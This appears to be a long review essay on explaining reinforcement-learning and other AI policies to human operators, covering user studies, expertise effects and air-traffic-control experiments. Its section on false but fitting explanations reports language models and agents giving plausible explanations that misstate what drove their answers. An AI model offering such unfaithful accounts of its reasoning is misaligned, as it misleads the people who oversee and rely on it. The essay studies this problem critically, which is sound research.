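CoXAM stores each part of an explanation as a separate memory, which is easier to recall if the reader has used it often and recently. This helps explain why decision trees are hard to remember. A path through three levels has ten items to recall: an attribute, a threshold and a branch at each level, plus the answer at the end. Someone who recalls each item 90% of the time would recall the whole path only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

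The model chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

value = chance of being right − γ × seconds needed

Here γ is the penalty for each second spent. In the wine task, CoXAM estimated that following the rules took 9.1 seconds and using the weights intuitively took 11.1 seconds. Suppose the chance of being right is 72% with the rules and 73% with the weights, and γ is 0.01. The rules then score 0.72 − 0.091 = 0.629 and the weights 0.73 − 0.111 = 0.619, so the model picks the rules although they are slightly less accurate. Operators with a train approaching a signal may also accept slightly lower accuracy to decide faster.

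CoXAM's average accuracy was typically within 2 percentage points of people's when predicting answers and within 5.5 when trying to change them. But the researchers had tuned it to each participant's responses, so the close match doesn't show that it could forecast how people will do with a new display. They recommend using it to form hypotheses before a user study, not to replace one. The sample also favours people who are good at reading explanations, because the researchers excluded another 300 volunteers who failed a comprehension check.

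There was another reason participants did poorly at making the network switch its answer. Both kinds of summary agreed with the network in 90% of the original cases, but they often put the threshold between the two answers in a different place. A participant could read the tree correctly and move a wine just past its threshold without changing the network's answer. An explanation accurate enough for predicting ordinary cases can therefore mislead people about what would change the decision.

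### Named concepts against saliency maps

Readers of a saliency map must work out what a bright patch means, and in Ms. Pac-Man they often got it wrong. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents explanations that state the meaning in the user's own vocabulary. Users first list concepts they think matter in a game, such as "the switch is on", and the researchers train a classifier to detect each one.

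When a player makes a move that fails, the program looks for the missing condition. It starts with every concept that is absent from the current situation, then samples other situations in which the same move works. It rules out any concept that is also absent from one of those situations, because the move worked without it. If "the switch is on" remains, the program explains that the move failed because the switch was off.

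In a test of this, graduate students played a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push boxes. After a failed move, 23 of them read which condition was missing, and 25 saw a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch. The first group solved the puzzle in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134 (p = 0.021). The first group also needed fewer steps (36 against 53).

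The named concept clearly helped, but it also revealed the solution. The students' task was to solve the puzzle themselves, not to predict an agent's behavior. In Zou and Borst's terms, the sentence gave domain information, a rule of the game, while the map gave engineering information about where an AI agent would look. The two explanations differed in content as well as in their fit with human reasoning, so the study can't show how much of the 90-second advantage came from the familiar wording.

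Other evidence suggests that people sometimes learn very little from heat maps. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested 455 people on heat maps of an image classifier's decisions, in three colour schemes. Average accuracy was 51%, although people were 73% confident. They were correct in 70% of cases when the right answer was positive and 33% when it was negative. These two rates add up to 103%, and the rates for someone who ignored the maps would add up to 100% on average. The study compared only heat maps, so it can't show whether the same people would have understood a sentence better.

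### When a fitting explanation is false

The strongest objection to designing explanations for fit is that people have little reason to question one that matches what they already believe. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily encourage confirmation bias. Their program therefore estimates how likely each explanation is to be correct and can report that the list of concepts is insufficient, whereas a program without such a check could always produce a reason that sounds right.

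Written rationales are especially likely to be plausible but unfaithful, like the one about the passenger connection, because many come from a program that composes a reason after the decision. Such a program could learn from railway staff which reasons usually apply, then give one of them regardless of what led to the agent's decision.

Language models have the same problem when they explain their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether a model's explanation mentions the concepts that most affect its answer, and finds that explanations can be plausible yet unfaithful. Researchers could test the railway rationale in the same way, by removing the connection from the simulation.

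Readers seem to be bad at spotting such errors. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), 40 people made 1,106 choices between explanations of an agent's behaviour. They did not prefer an expert's explanations to a language model's, even though the expert knew exactly how the agent behaved. Details the model made up did not influence their choices either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two further studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

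Making explanations more plausible doesn't reliably make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods meant to make classifiers use the evidence that people consider relevant. Some of these methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. Another reduced the classifiers' dependence on a misleading shortcut but made the explanations less faithful.

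However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) finds that language models that gave more plausible explanations also tended to give more faithful ones, although the sample was small and another language model judged the plausibility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict how they will behave when details of the question change. Other language models made those predictions, so it isn't clear that people would benefit as much. An explanation that is usually right may also fail in the unusual cases where an operator has to intervene.

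The case for exposing internals is strongest when the system makes mistakes. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people who see no explanation tend to assume that an AI will decide as they would. In its experiment with an image classifier, participants without explanations expected the classifier to be correct in 73% of trials. Saliency maps improved predictions when the classifier was wrong and made them slightly worse when it was right. In the strategy-game experiment, only people who had seen reward bars noticed that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of hitting its allies.

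Popowski and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't cover this kind of task, because detecting errors often requires some knowledge of a system's internals. Zou and Borst describe how an operator might use that knowledge when their drone program finds no path. She would first check why the drone needed a new path, then look for limits such as a low battery or a strong headwind. If these didn't explain the failure, she would examine the search itself. She might find that the program had divided the airspace into squares too large to show a gap between obstacles, which a description of the traffic would not have revealed.

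An explanation's fit with human reasoning is separate from its faithfulness to the policy. Reward bars can have both, while simplified decision trees give information about internals that can be unfaithful. An experiment has to vary fit and faithfulness independently to show which one helps.

### A test that separates fit from faithfulness

The experiment needs a policy with a hidden fault. Researchers could train the railway agent in a simulator where late freight trains nearly always coincide with a temporary speed restriction. The agent may then learn to hold the passenger train whenever the restriction is in force, whether or not a freight train is coming. To confirm this, the researchers would remove the freight train and the restriction one at a time and see which removal changes the agent's decision.

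They would then give four groups of dispatchers different explanations of the same holds:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the dispatcher's reasoning | "Holding because of the speed restriction" | "Holding for late freight" |
| Exposes internals | Bars showing how much each numbered input affects the Q-values | The same bars, with the values for the restriction and the freight train swapped |

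A fifth group would watch the agent without explanations. Other dispatchers should rate both sentences beforehand to check that they sound equally sensible, or the unfaithful one will also fit human reasoning better. The groups that see bars need a key to the numbered inputs. Otherwise they would have less information than the groups that read sentences, and the experiment would not be a fair test of fit.

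During the first part of the experiment, the freight train and the restriction appear together, so dispatchers can predict the holds from either one. The seeded errors come afterwards, when no explanations are shown. In some cases there is a restriction but no freight train, and the agent holds the passenger train unnecessarily. In others there is a late freight train but no restriction, and the agent sends the passenger train towards a blockage. Dispatchers predict what the agent will do and decide whether to stop it. Other cases where the agent is right would show whether they also stop it unnecessarily.

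If faithfulness is enough, both groups with faithful explanations will catch more errors than the groups with unfaithful ones. If people can use a faithful explanation only when it also fits their reasoning, then of these two groups, only the one that reads about the speed restriction will do well, not the one with faithful bars. The group that reads "Holding for late freight" may do worse than the group with no explanation, because people who have a satisfactory reason have little cause to look for another.

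By the usual sample-size formula, the study needs 32 people in each of the four explained groups, or 128 in all, to detect an average benefit of faithfulness of half a standard deviation. It needs about four times as many to show that this benefit depends on how well the explanations fit human reasoning, so the first version of the study would probably have to use students trained on a simplified railway, with explanations that fit what they had learned.

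Faithfulness can be hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. The hidden fault makes faithfulness easier to establish, because the researchers know what the agent relies on and can check it by rerunning the policy with altered inputs.

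No published study appears to have run this experiment in full, though several have run parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* used a suitable task, in which 70 people tried to identify what had caused an agent to fail. But it compared one kind of explanation with none, so it did not vary fit and faithfulness separately. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 people saw explanations made by humans or by machines, for right and wrong answers. But each explanation was correct exactly when its answer was, so no one saw a right answer with a wrong explanation.

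*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes closest, because it varied both how accurate a classifier was and how truthful its explanations were. With the most accurate classifier, people reported about the same trust whether the explanations were truthful or random, but they changed their answers to match its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. The study did not vary how well the explanations fitted people's reasoning.

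## How expertise changes the effect

Most participants in the experiments on learned policies were students or online volunteers with less than an hour's experience with the agent. An operator with fifteen years in a control room might get more from the same explanation because she can see what it implies, or less because she already knows most of what it contains.

### Three kinds of expertise

A study that compares "experts" with "novices" has to specify what the experts know. An experienced dispatcher may never have heard of a Q-value, while the engineer who trained the agent can read Q-values but couldn't run the junction.

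| Expertise | What the person knows | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| In the task | How to run the railway | Qualifications, years in the job, or a score on the task without the agent |
| In AI | How learned policies work in general | A knowledge test or a list of courses taken |
| With this system | How this particular agent behaves | Hours spent supervising it, or accuracy at predicting its actions without an explanation |

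Years in the job are easy to record but can be a misleading measure of expertise, since a dispatcher may have spent ten years on a quiet branch line. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) distinguishes professional expertise, which takes years of practice, from fluency in one class of problems. Fluent people typically skip to a late stage of the solution. This suggests a quick test of dispatchers' fluency: show them a conflict between two trains for a few seconds and ask for their next move.

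Which kind of expertise matters depends on the content of the explanation. "Holding four minutes for late freight" adds little for a dispatcher who can see the freight train and knows the single track. She would learn something from a note that the agent's position data is two minutes old, however long she has worked on the railway, but a colleague who has supervised the agent for six months would already know this.

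### Why guidance can burden experts

Explanations may stop helping as people learn. Research on teaching has found an expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can lose its value for advanced learners or even hold them back.

Kalyuga attributes this effect to the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new items at once. Beginners have no stored knowledge to organise what they see, so without guidance they resort to trial and error, which uses up their attention. Experts have stored patterns that let them treat many details as one item. Comparing guidance with what they already know takes attention without teaching them anything, and it takes even more when the guidance describes the problem differently from the way they think about it.

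The evidence for the effect in teaching is fairly strong. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did worse (d = −0.428).

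The effect does not fully reverse in every experiment. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment in which students learned coordinate geometry from worked examples or from practice problems. Worked examples were better for the less knowledgeable students and made no significant difference for the others. For a railway, a display that stops helping dispatchers as they gain experience wastes some screen space, which is a much smaller problem than making the best dispatchers worse.

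Supervising an agent also differs from studying geometry because the agent's reasons may be wrong. An expert gains nothing by spending time reconciling a correct worked example with her own method, but when an agent's reason conflicts with the dispatcher's own view, the conflict may be the first sign of an error. Working through it is then part of the dispatcher's job. An experiment in which the agent never makes a serious mistake will measure the extra effort this takes but not its benefit.

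### Building a house with an explained robot

The second Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues is the most direct evidence that explanations can help some people and slow others down while they work with an agent. Thirty people aged 18 to 23 each built the same four-level house of 89 objects, first alone and then three times with a robot.

The robot followed the same policy each time. The screen showed no explanation, a short status phrase or the robot's decision tree, in random order. Half of the participants saw explanations only of how the robot chose its own actions. The other half also saw how it inferred what the person was doing. The outcome was the time taken to finish the house.

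Paleja and colleagues noticed that the times for building alone fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, and analysed them separately:

- Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, and sooner than with the tree (both p < 0.05). The tree brought them no significant benefit over no explanation.
- Experts took longer with explanations than without them (p < 0.05). They were also slower when they saw both parts of the policy than when they saw only one (p < 0.05).

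The ratings did not show this split. Participants as a whole rated the robot that showed its tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot that explained nothing, and they felt closer to it. A designer looking only at these ratings would not have known that experts worked more slowly with explanations.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it only distracted them. Experts slowed down more with the fuller explanation, which fits this account. But the researchers had tuned the robot to be highly collaborative, so there was little that experts needed to be warned about.

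### What the split can support

The labels "expert" and "novice" overstate the difference between the groups. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, because the researchers excluded people who might still be learning the controls. The novices were therefore slower players rather than beginners. How fast someone builds alone may also reflect quick hands as much as knowledge of how to plan the work. Neither group had worked with the robot before.

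The researchers also made the split after looking at the data. They based it on a task that people completed before they met the robot, so the outcome didn't affect who counted as an expert. But they could have divided people by hours played, or not at all, and each option gives another chance of finding a significant result. Using each person's solo time as a continuous measure would have avoided choosing a cut-off.

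Another weakness is that the paper tests each group separately and does not directly test the difference between them. The tests also compare different things, since the novices' gain came from the short phrase alone and the experts' loss came from explanations in general. The experts' result was close to the significance threshold (t(33) = 2.09, p ≈ 0.04). With 13 novices, even a design that compares people with themselves will usually miss a benefit smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, so the tree may have helped them somewhat.

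The two effects point in opposite directions, which makes a real difference between the groups more believable than if one group's effect had only fallen short of significance. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment on expertise, but it is too uncertain to justify removing explanations from experienced operators' screens.

### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, looked at computing experience instead. This is the highway study that scored predictions by confidence. Its 231 participants, recruited online, each received one of four explanations of the same simulated car:

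- a decision tree three levels deep
- a paragraph of text that a template generated from the tree
- a simplified version of that text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program written as if-else statements.

All four formats contained the same rules, which were the car's actual policy, so they were equally faithful. The policy came from a collection that people had specified by hand. It had the same form as trees that reinforcement learning can produce, but nobody had to extract it from a neural network.

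Participants watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached the finish line or crashed. They then answered the four prediction questions without the explanation, answered them again with it, and rated the explanation.

People answered more questions correctly with the tree than with the simplified text (an estimated 1.26 more out of four, p < 0.001) or the original text (1.14 more, p < 0.01). This may be because a tree lets readers follow one branch and ignore the rest, while in a paragraph they have to find the relevant sentence.

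People still rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001). They found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats. Tambwekar and Gombolay suspect that a simulated car on a screen felt too harmless for trust to matter. Seeing the crash made people like the agent less but did not significantly affect their prediction scores.

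Computing experience changed these results. On the score weighted by confidence, the tree beat the simplified text by an estimated 2.52 points. For people with little computing experience, the comparison shifted by 2.16 points in favour of the simplified text. In a statistical model of this kind, the first figure normally describes people outside the low-experience group. If so, the tree's advantage for people with little experience was only

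2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points

The paper doesn't specify which group the first figure describes, so this calculation is tentative. On this reading, people with little experience did relatively better with simplified text, but no better than with the tree. The program's shift of 1.44 points would erase its 1.41-point advantage over the simplified text. That would fit the comments from people who couldn't program, one of whom called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

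Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, which is about 11 or 12 per format. Participants rated their own experience on a four-point scale, so someone who had taken one evening class might choose the same answer as a professional developer. Tambwekar and Gombolay plan to replace the rating with a short quiz.

The experiment also can't show how much any explanation format helps beyond watching the car, because nobody answered the questions a second time without an explanation. Some of the improvement could come from repetition. The experiment barely tests task expertise, because nearly everyone knows how cars behave on a highway. Its results don't show that experienced railway dispatchers need decision trees, since few dispatchers are programmers.

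### The same numbers with and without an AI background

People who know about AI might be expected to read explanations more critically. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, tested how 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no AI background judged three robots. All three robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava with identical moves, which came from one Q-learning policy. They differed only in what they displayed:

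- The first gave a reason in ordinary language for each move.
- The second just announced the move, as in "I will move right".
- The third displayed the Q-values of the possible moves, without labels or any sign of which number belonged to which move.

After watching the robots succeed and fail, people ranked them on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, confidence in their ability, and willingness to give them a second chance. Across both groups, the robot that gave reasons ranked first and the one that gave numbers ranked last.

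The groups disagreed about the other two robots. People without an AI background had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher (odds ratio 1.99), and the AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher (2.15). The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but judged the numerical robot more intelligent. Some wrote that they could use the numbers to debug it, although they didn't know what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest value.

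The other group was impressed for a different reason. Several people took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. They valued the announcements as confirmation that the robot was carrying out its planned actions, although Ehsan and colleagues had not designed the announcements for that purpose.

Knowing about AI therefore gave people a more technical reason to trust the numbers and did not protect them from trusting the numbers too much. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, warns that a dishonest designer could win trust by displaying manipulated numbers. The popularity of the written reasons deserves the same suspicion, because they came from a language program built to produce plausible reasons, while the unpopular numbers were the values that had determined the moves.

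The way Ehsan and colleagues formed their groups is a model for other studies. They set the entry rules after pilot tests and before the main study, and every participant took a knowledge test, rated their own knowledge and reported any AI classes they had taken. The groups were similar in age and education, but one came from a university course and the other from an online marketplace, which could explain some of the difference in their responses. Because participants ranked their impressions and never predicted a robot's move, the experiment can't show which group understood the robots better.

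### Other differences between people

Education, age and habits of thinking could also matter. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed how 698 people in the United States ranked six explanation styles. Each person read about one decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation.

Explanations that listed all the causes ranked first overall, which fits poorly with the theory that people want only one or two. But people whose loan had been refused in the story preferred explanations of what would have changed the decision, or of how they differed from someone who got a loan.

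More educated people were more likely to find the full list understandable. Most of the other links with personal traits were weak. For instance, men scored slightly higher on a rational decision style (a standardised effect of 0.19), and people with that style felt slightly more able to look into the decision (0.07). Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, which is far too small to guide the design of a display.

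Ahn and colleagues measured preferences and perceived understanding, and acknowledge that neither shows how well people understood. Preferences are also a risky basis for personalising explanations. In the highway study, giving people the format they rated most useful would often have meant removing the tree that helped them predict what the car would do.

There is less evidence about performance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on decisions in tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance under some conditions, particularly for novices. That agrees with the research on teaching, but tutoring decisions don't involve supervising a policy while it acts.

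### How to test expertise properly

Before collecting data, researchers should decide which kind of expertise to study, how to measure it and where to set any cut-off. They should then recruit enough people at each level. A general sample won't include enough, as the 46 people with computing experience show. Some professions already have groups with different levels of expertise, such as instructors and students in air traffic control.

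The analysis has to test the interaction, which is the difference between the benefit to experts and the benefit to novices. Separate tests for each group can't replace it, because one gain can be significant and the other not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. Suppose explanations raise novices' scores by 0.5 standard deviations and experts' by 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The novices' gain is significant (p = 0.01) and the experts' is not (p = 0.32), but the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, which gives p = 0.29. The data are consistent with the same benefit for both groups. Because the difference has a larger standard error than either gain, a study of expertise can need several hundred people to detect even a moderate difference.

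If expertise is a matter of degree, it is better to keep it that way:

score = β₀ + β₁E + β₂X + β₃EX

Here E is 1 with explanations and 0 without, and X is the person's expertise, for example in years. The benefit of explanations at expertise X is β₁ + β₃X. If β₁ is 8 percentage points and β₃ is −1 point per year, a new dispatcher gains 8 points, one with five years' experience gains 3, and the benefit reaches zero at eight years. To show that explanations harm experts, a study would need enough dispatchers with more than eight years' experience. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of work with AI, uses years of professional experience in this way. The link between using AI-generated content and the quality of the work was stronger for less experienced professionals (p = 0.015).

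Easy questions can produce a false expertise reversal. If experts already predict 95% of the agent's actions correctly by watching, an explanation can raise their score by at most 5 percentage points, while novices who start at 50% can gain up to 50. Studies should include some scenarios that experts get wrong without an explanation.

Researchers can't randomly assign fifteen years on the railway or a degree in AI, so groups that differ in these ways may differ in others too. They could, however, randomly assign experience with the agent by having half of the dispatchers supervise it without explanations for ten sessions before the experiment, while the other half supervise a different agent. If explanations then help the second group more, familiarity with the agent is the likely cause. The experiment would also help show whether a display that is useful in the first week should still be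 there after six months.

A study should test detail on demand as a separate condition. One group would see no explanation, a second would always see the short reason and the full tree, and a third would see the short reason with a button that opens the tree. Kalyuga's account supports the third design, because operators can get guidance where they lack knowledge and skip the rest. However, the button also adds a decision and a click at busy moments.

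Researchers should compare everyone assigned to the button, whether or not they pressed it, with everyone in the other groups. People who press it may be more careful or more confused to begin with, so comparing them with people who don't would mix up the effect of the tree with the reasons for opening it. Researchers can still use the log of presses to see whether experienced dispatchers open the tree when they need it or only when they already suspect a problem, provided the scenarios include a failure with no visible warning, such as the slow data feed.

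## Studies with air traffic controllers and other working operators

An air traffic controller often has a plan before an AI's advice appears, is responsible for the aircraft, and may have less than a minute to decide. Students who work with an agent in a game, by contrast, have no settled way of playing it and face no consequences for following bad advice.

Most experiments with controllers concern en-route conflicts, which occur at high altitude between airports. A program detects that aircraft will pass too close to each other and proposes a solution, such as turning one of them 15 degrees to the right. The controller then decides whether to use it. The two experiments with the most detailed results made little use of reinforcement learning.

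### Three displays of one solution

ARTIMATION, a European project on transparency in air traffic control, used a genetic algorithm to resolve conflicts between aircraft. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm works. It starts with many candidate solutions and scores each one on how long the aircraft are in conflict, how long their routes are and how many turns the controller has to order. It then keeps mostly the best candidates, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. Because the algorithm runs a new search for each conflict instead of using a learned policy, the experiment is only indirect evidence about explaining reinforcement learning.

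Controllers saw the program's solutions in three forms:

- The bare solution showed the new routes, the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added what the search had tried, with green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come into conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller didn't act at once.

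For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. There were 10 experts and 11 students according to the paper's abstract, but 11 experts and 10 students according to its methods section. The second count is probably right, because 11 experts gave their preferences in the debriefings. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to leave for their first control centres.

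The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

| Statement | Conflict | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Participants rated the solution without extra information the easiest to understand, and the extra information didn't make them feel they knew the reasons any better. But these averages can't cover all 21 participants. The average of 21 whole-number ratings can be 4.52 (95/21) or 4.57 (96/21), but not the reported 4.56. Nine ratings can average 4.56 (41/9), and nine people could also have produced 43 of the 45 averages in the paper's tables.

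Hurter and colleagues also report how each group rated its understanding of how the advice came about. The experts' average ratings were 4.0 for the bare solution, 3.5 for the heat map and 3.2 for the storyboard, and the students' were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. The experts' differences were not significant, but when the researchers combined the two questions about understanding, the bare solution scored significantly higher than the storyboard (p = 0.03). So the explanations may have left people less sure of the reasons, and there is no sign that they helped.

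All 11 experts preferred the bare solution, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students chose it for future use, three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = 0.009) and were more willing to treat it as equal to their own solution. They also said more often that a different proposal made them doubt their own, which could be dangerous when the proposal is wrong.

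Experienced controllers objected that the program tended to move fewer aircraft than they would. They often turn several aircraft slightly so that no single flight bears the whole delay. The heat map didn't address this objection, because it showed where each aircraft could fly but not that the program penalized solutions for each extra instruction.

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when controllers have to decide very quickly, and using them in training and debriefing. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second, because nobody in the experiment trained with the explanations. The researchers also measured performance by asking participants whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate, so the results don't show which display led to the best solutions.

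### Brain recordings that point the other way

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, published in 2026, evidently covers the same 21 people. It compares only the bare solution and the heat map, and estimates workload from the brain's electrical activity:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity further back

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha to fall, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio suggests harder work. The ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034) for both experts and students. The display accounted for less than 2% of the total variation in the ratio, most of which came from differences between people.

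Participants were also more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which found the bare solution more acceptable (p = 0.033) using the same two questions about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future. One analysis may contain a mistake, or the two may have used different sets of answers. In the 2026 paper's interviews, the experts again favoured the bare solution, which fits the earlier result.

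The lower workload could also mean that people examined the solution less closely. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which would have helped to check this.

### Advice in the controller's own style

Designers can give controllers advice that resembles what the controllers would have done themselves, instead of explaining unfamiliar advice. Researchers call this resemblance strategic conformance. In an earlier project, MUFASA, researchers recorded how 16 controllers solved conflicts and later showed them their own solutions disguised as machine advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster.

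MAHALO, a European project that ended in 2022, tested matching and transparency together. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The Italians had an average of 21 years' experience and the Swedes 16.5.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, which were six situations repeated six times. The researchers could rotate the airspace so that controllers wouldn't recognise a repeat. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised a program that gave one of three kinds of advice:

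- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. There was too little data to train a reliable neural network for each person, so the researchers looked for consistent patterns in that person's solutions and built the advice from those.
- Group advice came from a network that learned from the controllers' solutions, 720 of them for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one. It took a picture of the conflict and chose a label such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees right". This is supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers.
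- Optimal advice ignored the controllers' habits. It came from an existing formula that treats other aircraft as repelling and the destination as attracting. A Q-learning agent adjusted how much separation the formula aimed for and how far ahead it looked, so as to avoid conflicts with little detour.

Reinforcement learning therefore produced only the optimal advice, by tuning a conventional formula.

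Transparency also had three levels. At the lowest level, controllers saw a line showing the advised heading. At the middle level, they also saw a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a written explanation with the separation distance the advice was meant to achieve. The displays gave operational and domain information, which Zou and Borst distinguish from engineering information, and did not show how the network or the Q-learning agent worked.

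Every controller handled each of two conflicts nine times, once for each combination of advice and transparency. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees or make larger changes. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft instead.

### Whether matching or transparency did more

Transparency had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers reacted slightly worse when they had more information. But the study could have missed a moderate effect. With 18 Italians and 14 Swedes in the analysis, a simple comparison of two displays had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.66 standard deviations for the Italians (2.8/√18) or 0.75 for the Swedes (2.8/√14).

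The kind of advice mattered more, but personal advice didn't always win:

| Experiment | Conflict | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | A | Optimal, over personal and group |
| Italy | B | No overall difference |
| Sweden | A | Personal and optimal, over group |
| Sweden | B | Personal and group, over optimal |

In Italy, the optimal advice came early and aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10. The personal advice reflected individual habits less closely than its name implies, because most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two. Six attempts at a situation were often too few to reveal a stable habit.

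Westin and colleagues then split the controllers in half by how close their usual separation distance was to the target in the optimal advice. The closer half generally reacted better. In Italian conflict B, with the written explanation on the screen, the closer half typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles (p < 0.001).

The researchers chose this split after noticing that the controllers' habits fell into two clusters, so the result needs to be replicated. Seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of transparency gave up to 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports 11 significant ones, ten of them in the expected direction. That is more than chance would readily explain, although the measures overlap.

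Controllers seem to care about particular features of a solution, above all the separation distance, and transparency probably helps them see whether the advice suits them. Learning that the program aims for 10 miles of separation will please controllers who prefer 10 miles and put off those who prefer 7. These reactions can cancel out in an average, which would explain why transparency seemed to have no overall effect.

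Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same project. They find the greatest benefit in matched advice with low transparency, and argue that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a supervisor has to find out whether it is. The experiment measured whether controllers liked and accepted the advice, and didn't test whether they would catch unsafe advice.

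Acceptance can even fall when supervision improves. Suppose a controller receives 20 recommendations, 16 safe and four unsafe:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe recommendations accepted | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Unsafe recommendations accepted | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All recommendations accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Right decisions | 80% | 90% |

The MAHALO project's official summary, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, was published by CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. It includes a similar thought experiment, in which transparency raises acceptance of a good algorithm and lowers acceptance of a poor one. It also warns that personalised advice could push controllers towards one way of working. MAHALO's program always turned a single aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both aircraft slightly.

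### How much to explain, and when

Controllers want more explanation in some situations than in others. ARTIMATION's participants generally preferred to call up the tools when they needed them. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explaining most when the system and the controller disagree, whether the system detects the disagreement or the controller asks for a reason. The 2026 paper on brain recordings describes an earlier study in which controllers valued explanations when they had to document a decision or settle a disagreement with the AI, but often didn't need them when the advice was what they expected.

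Showing an explanation only when the operator and the agent disagree would demand less of the operator's attention, but it wouldn't help the operator notice a mistake they both make. For these cases, the display could include a warning that doesn't depend on disagreement, such as one that appears when the agent's data is old.

TAPAS, another European project, tested explained AI with Spanish controllers, trainers and industry representatives. They used it to resolve conflicts and to manage traffic flow, which is less urgent, and some simulations automated more of the work than others. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, compares the AI's advice to chess moves, some of which need no explanation while others need a lot. He argues that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add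 anything, and users "simply have to trust the underlying logic".

This is the coordinator's view, not a finding about what controllers said. He also reports "impressive user acceptance", based on observation and feedback. His point about complexity matches what ARTIMATION's experts said about the storyboard. But when an explanation is too complex to use, the controller needs some other evidence for trusting the system, such as how often it has been right in similar traffic.

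More recently, researchers have tried to decide during design how much a system should explain. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) treat selective explanation as part of designing a digital assistant that adapts to controllers' work.

### Grading agents like trainee controllers

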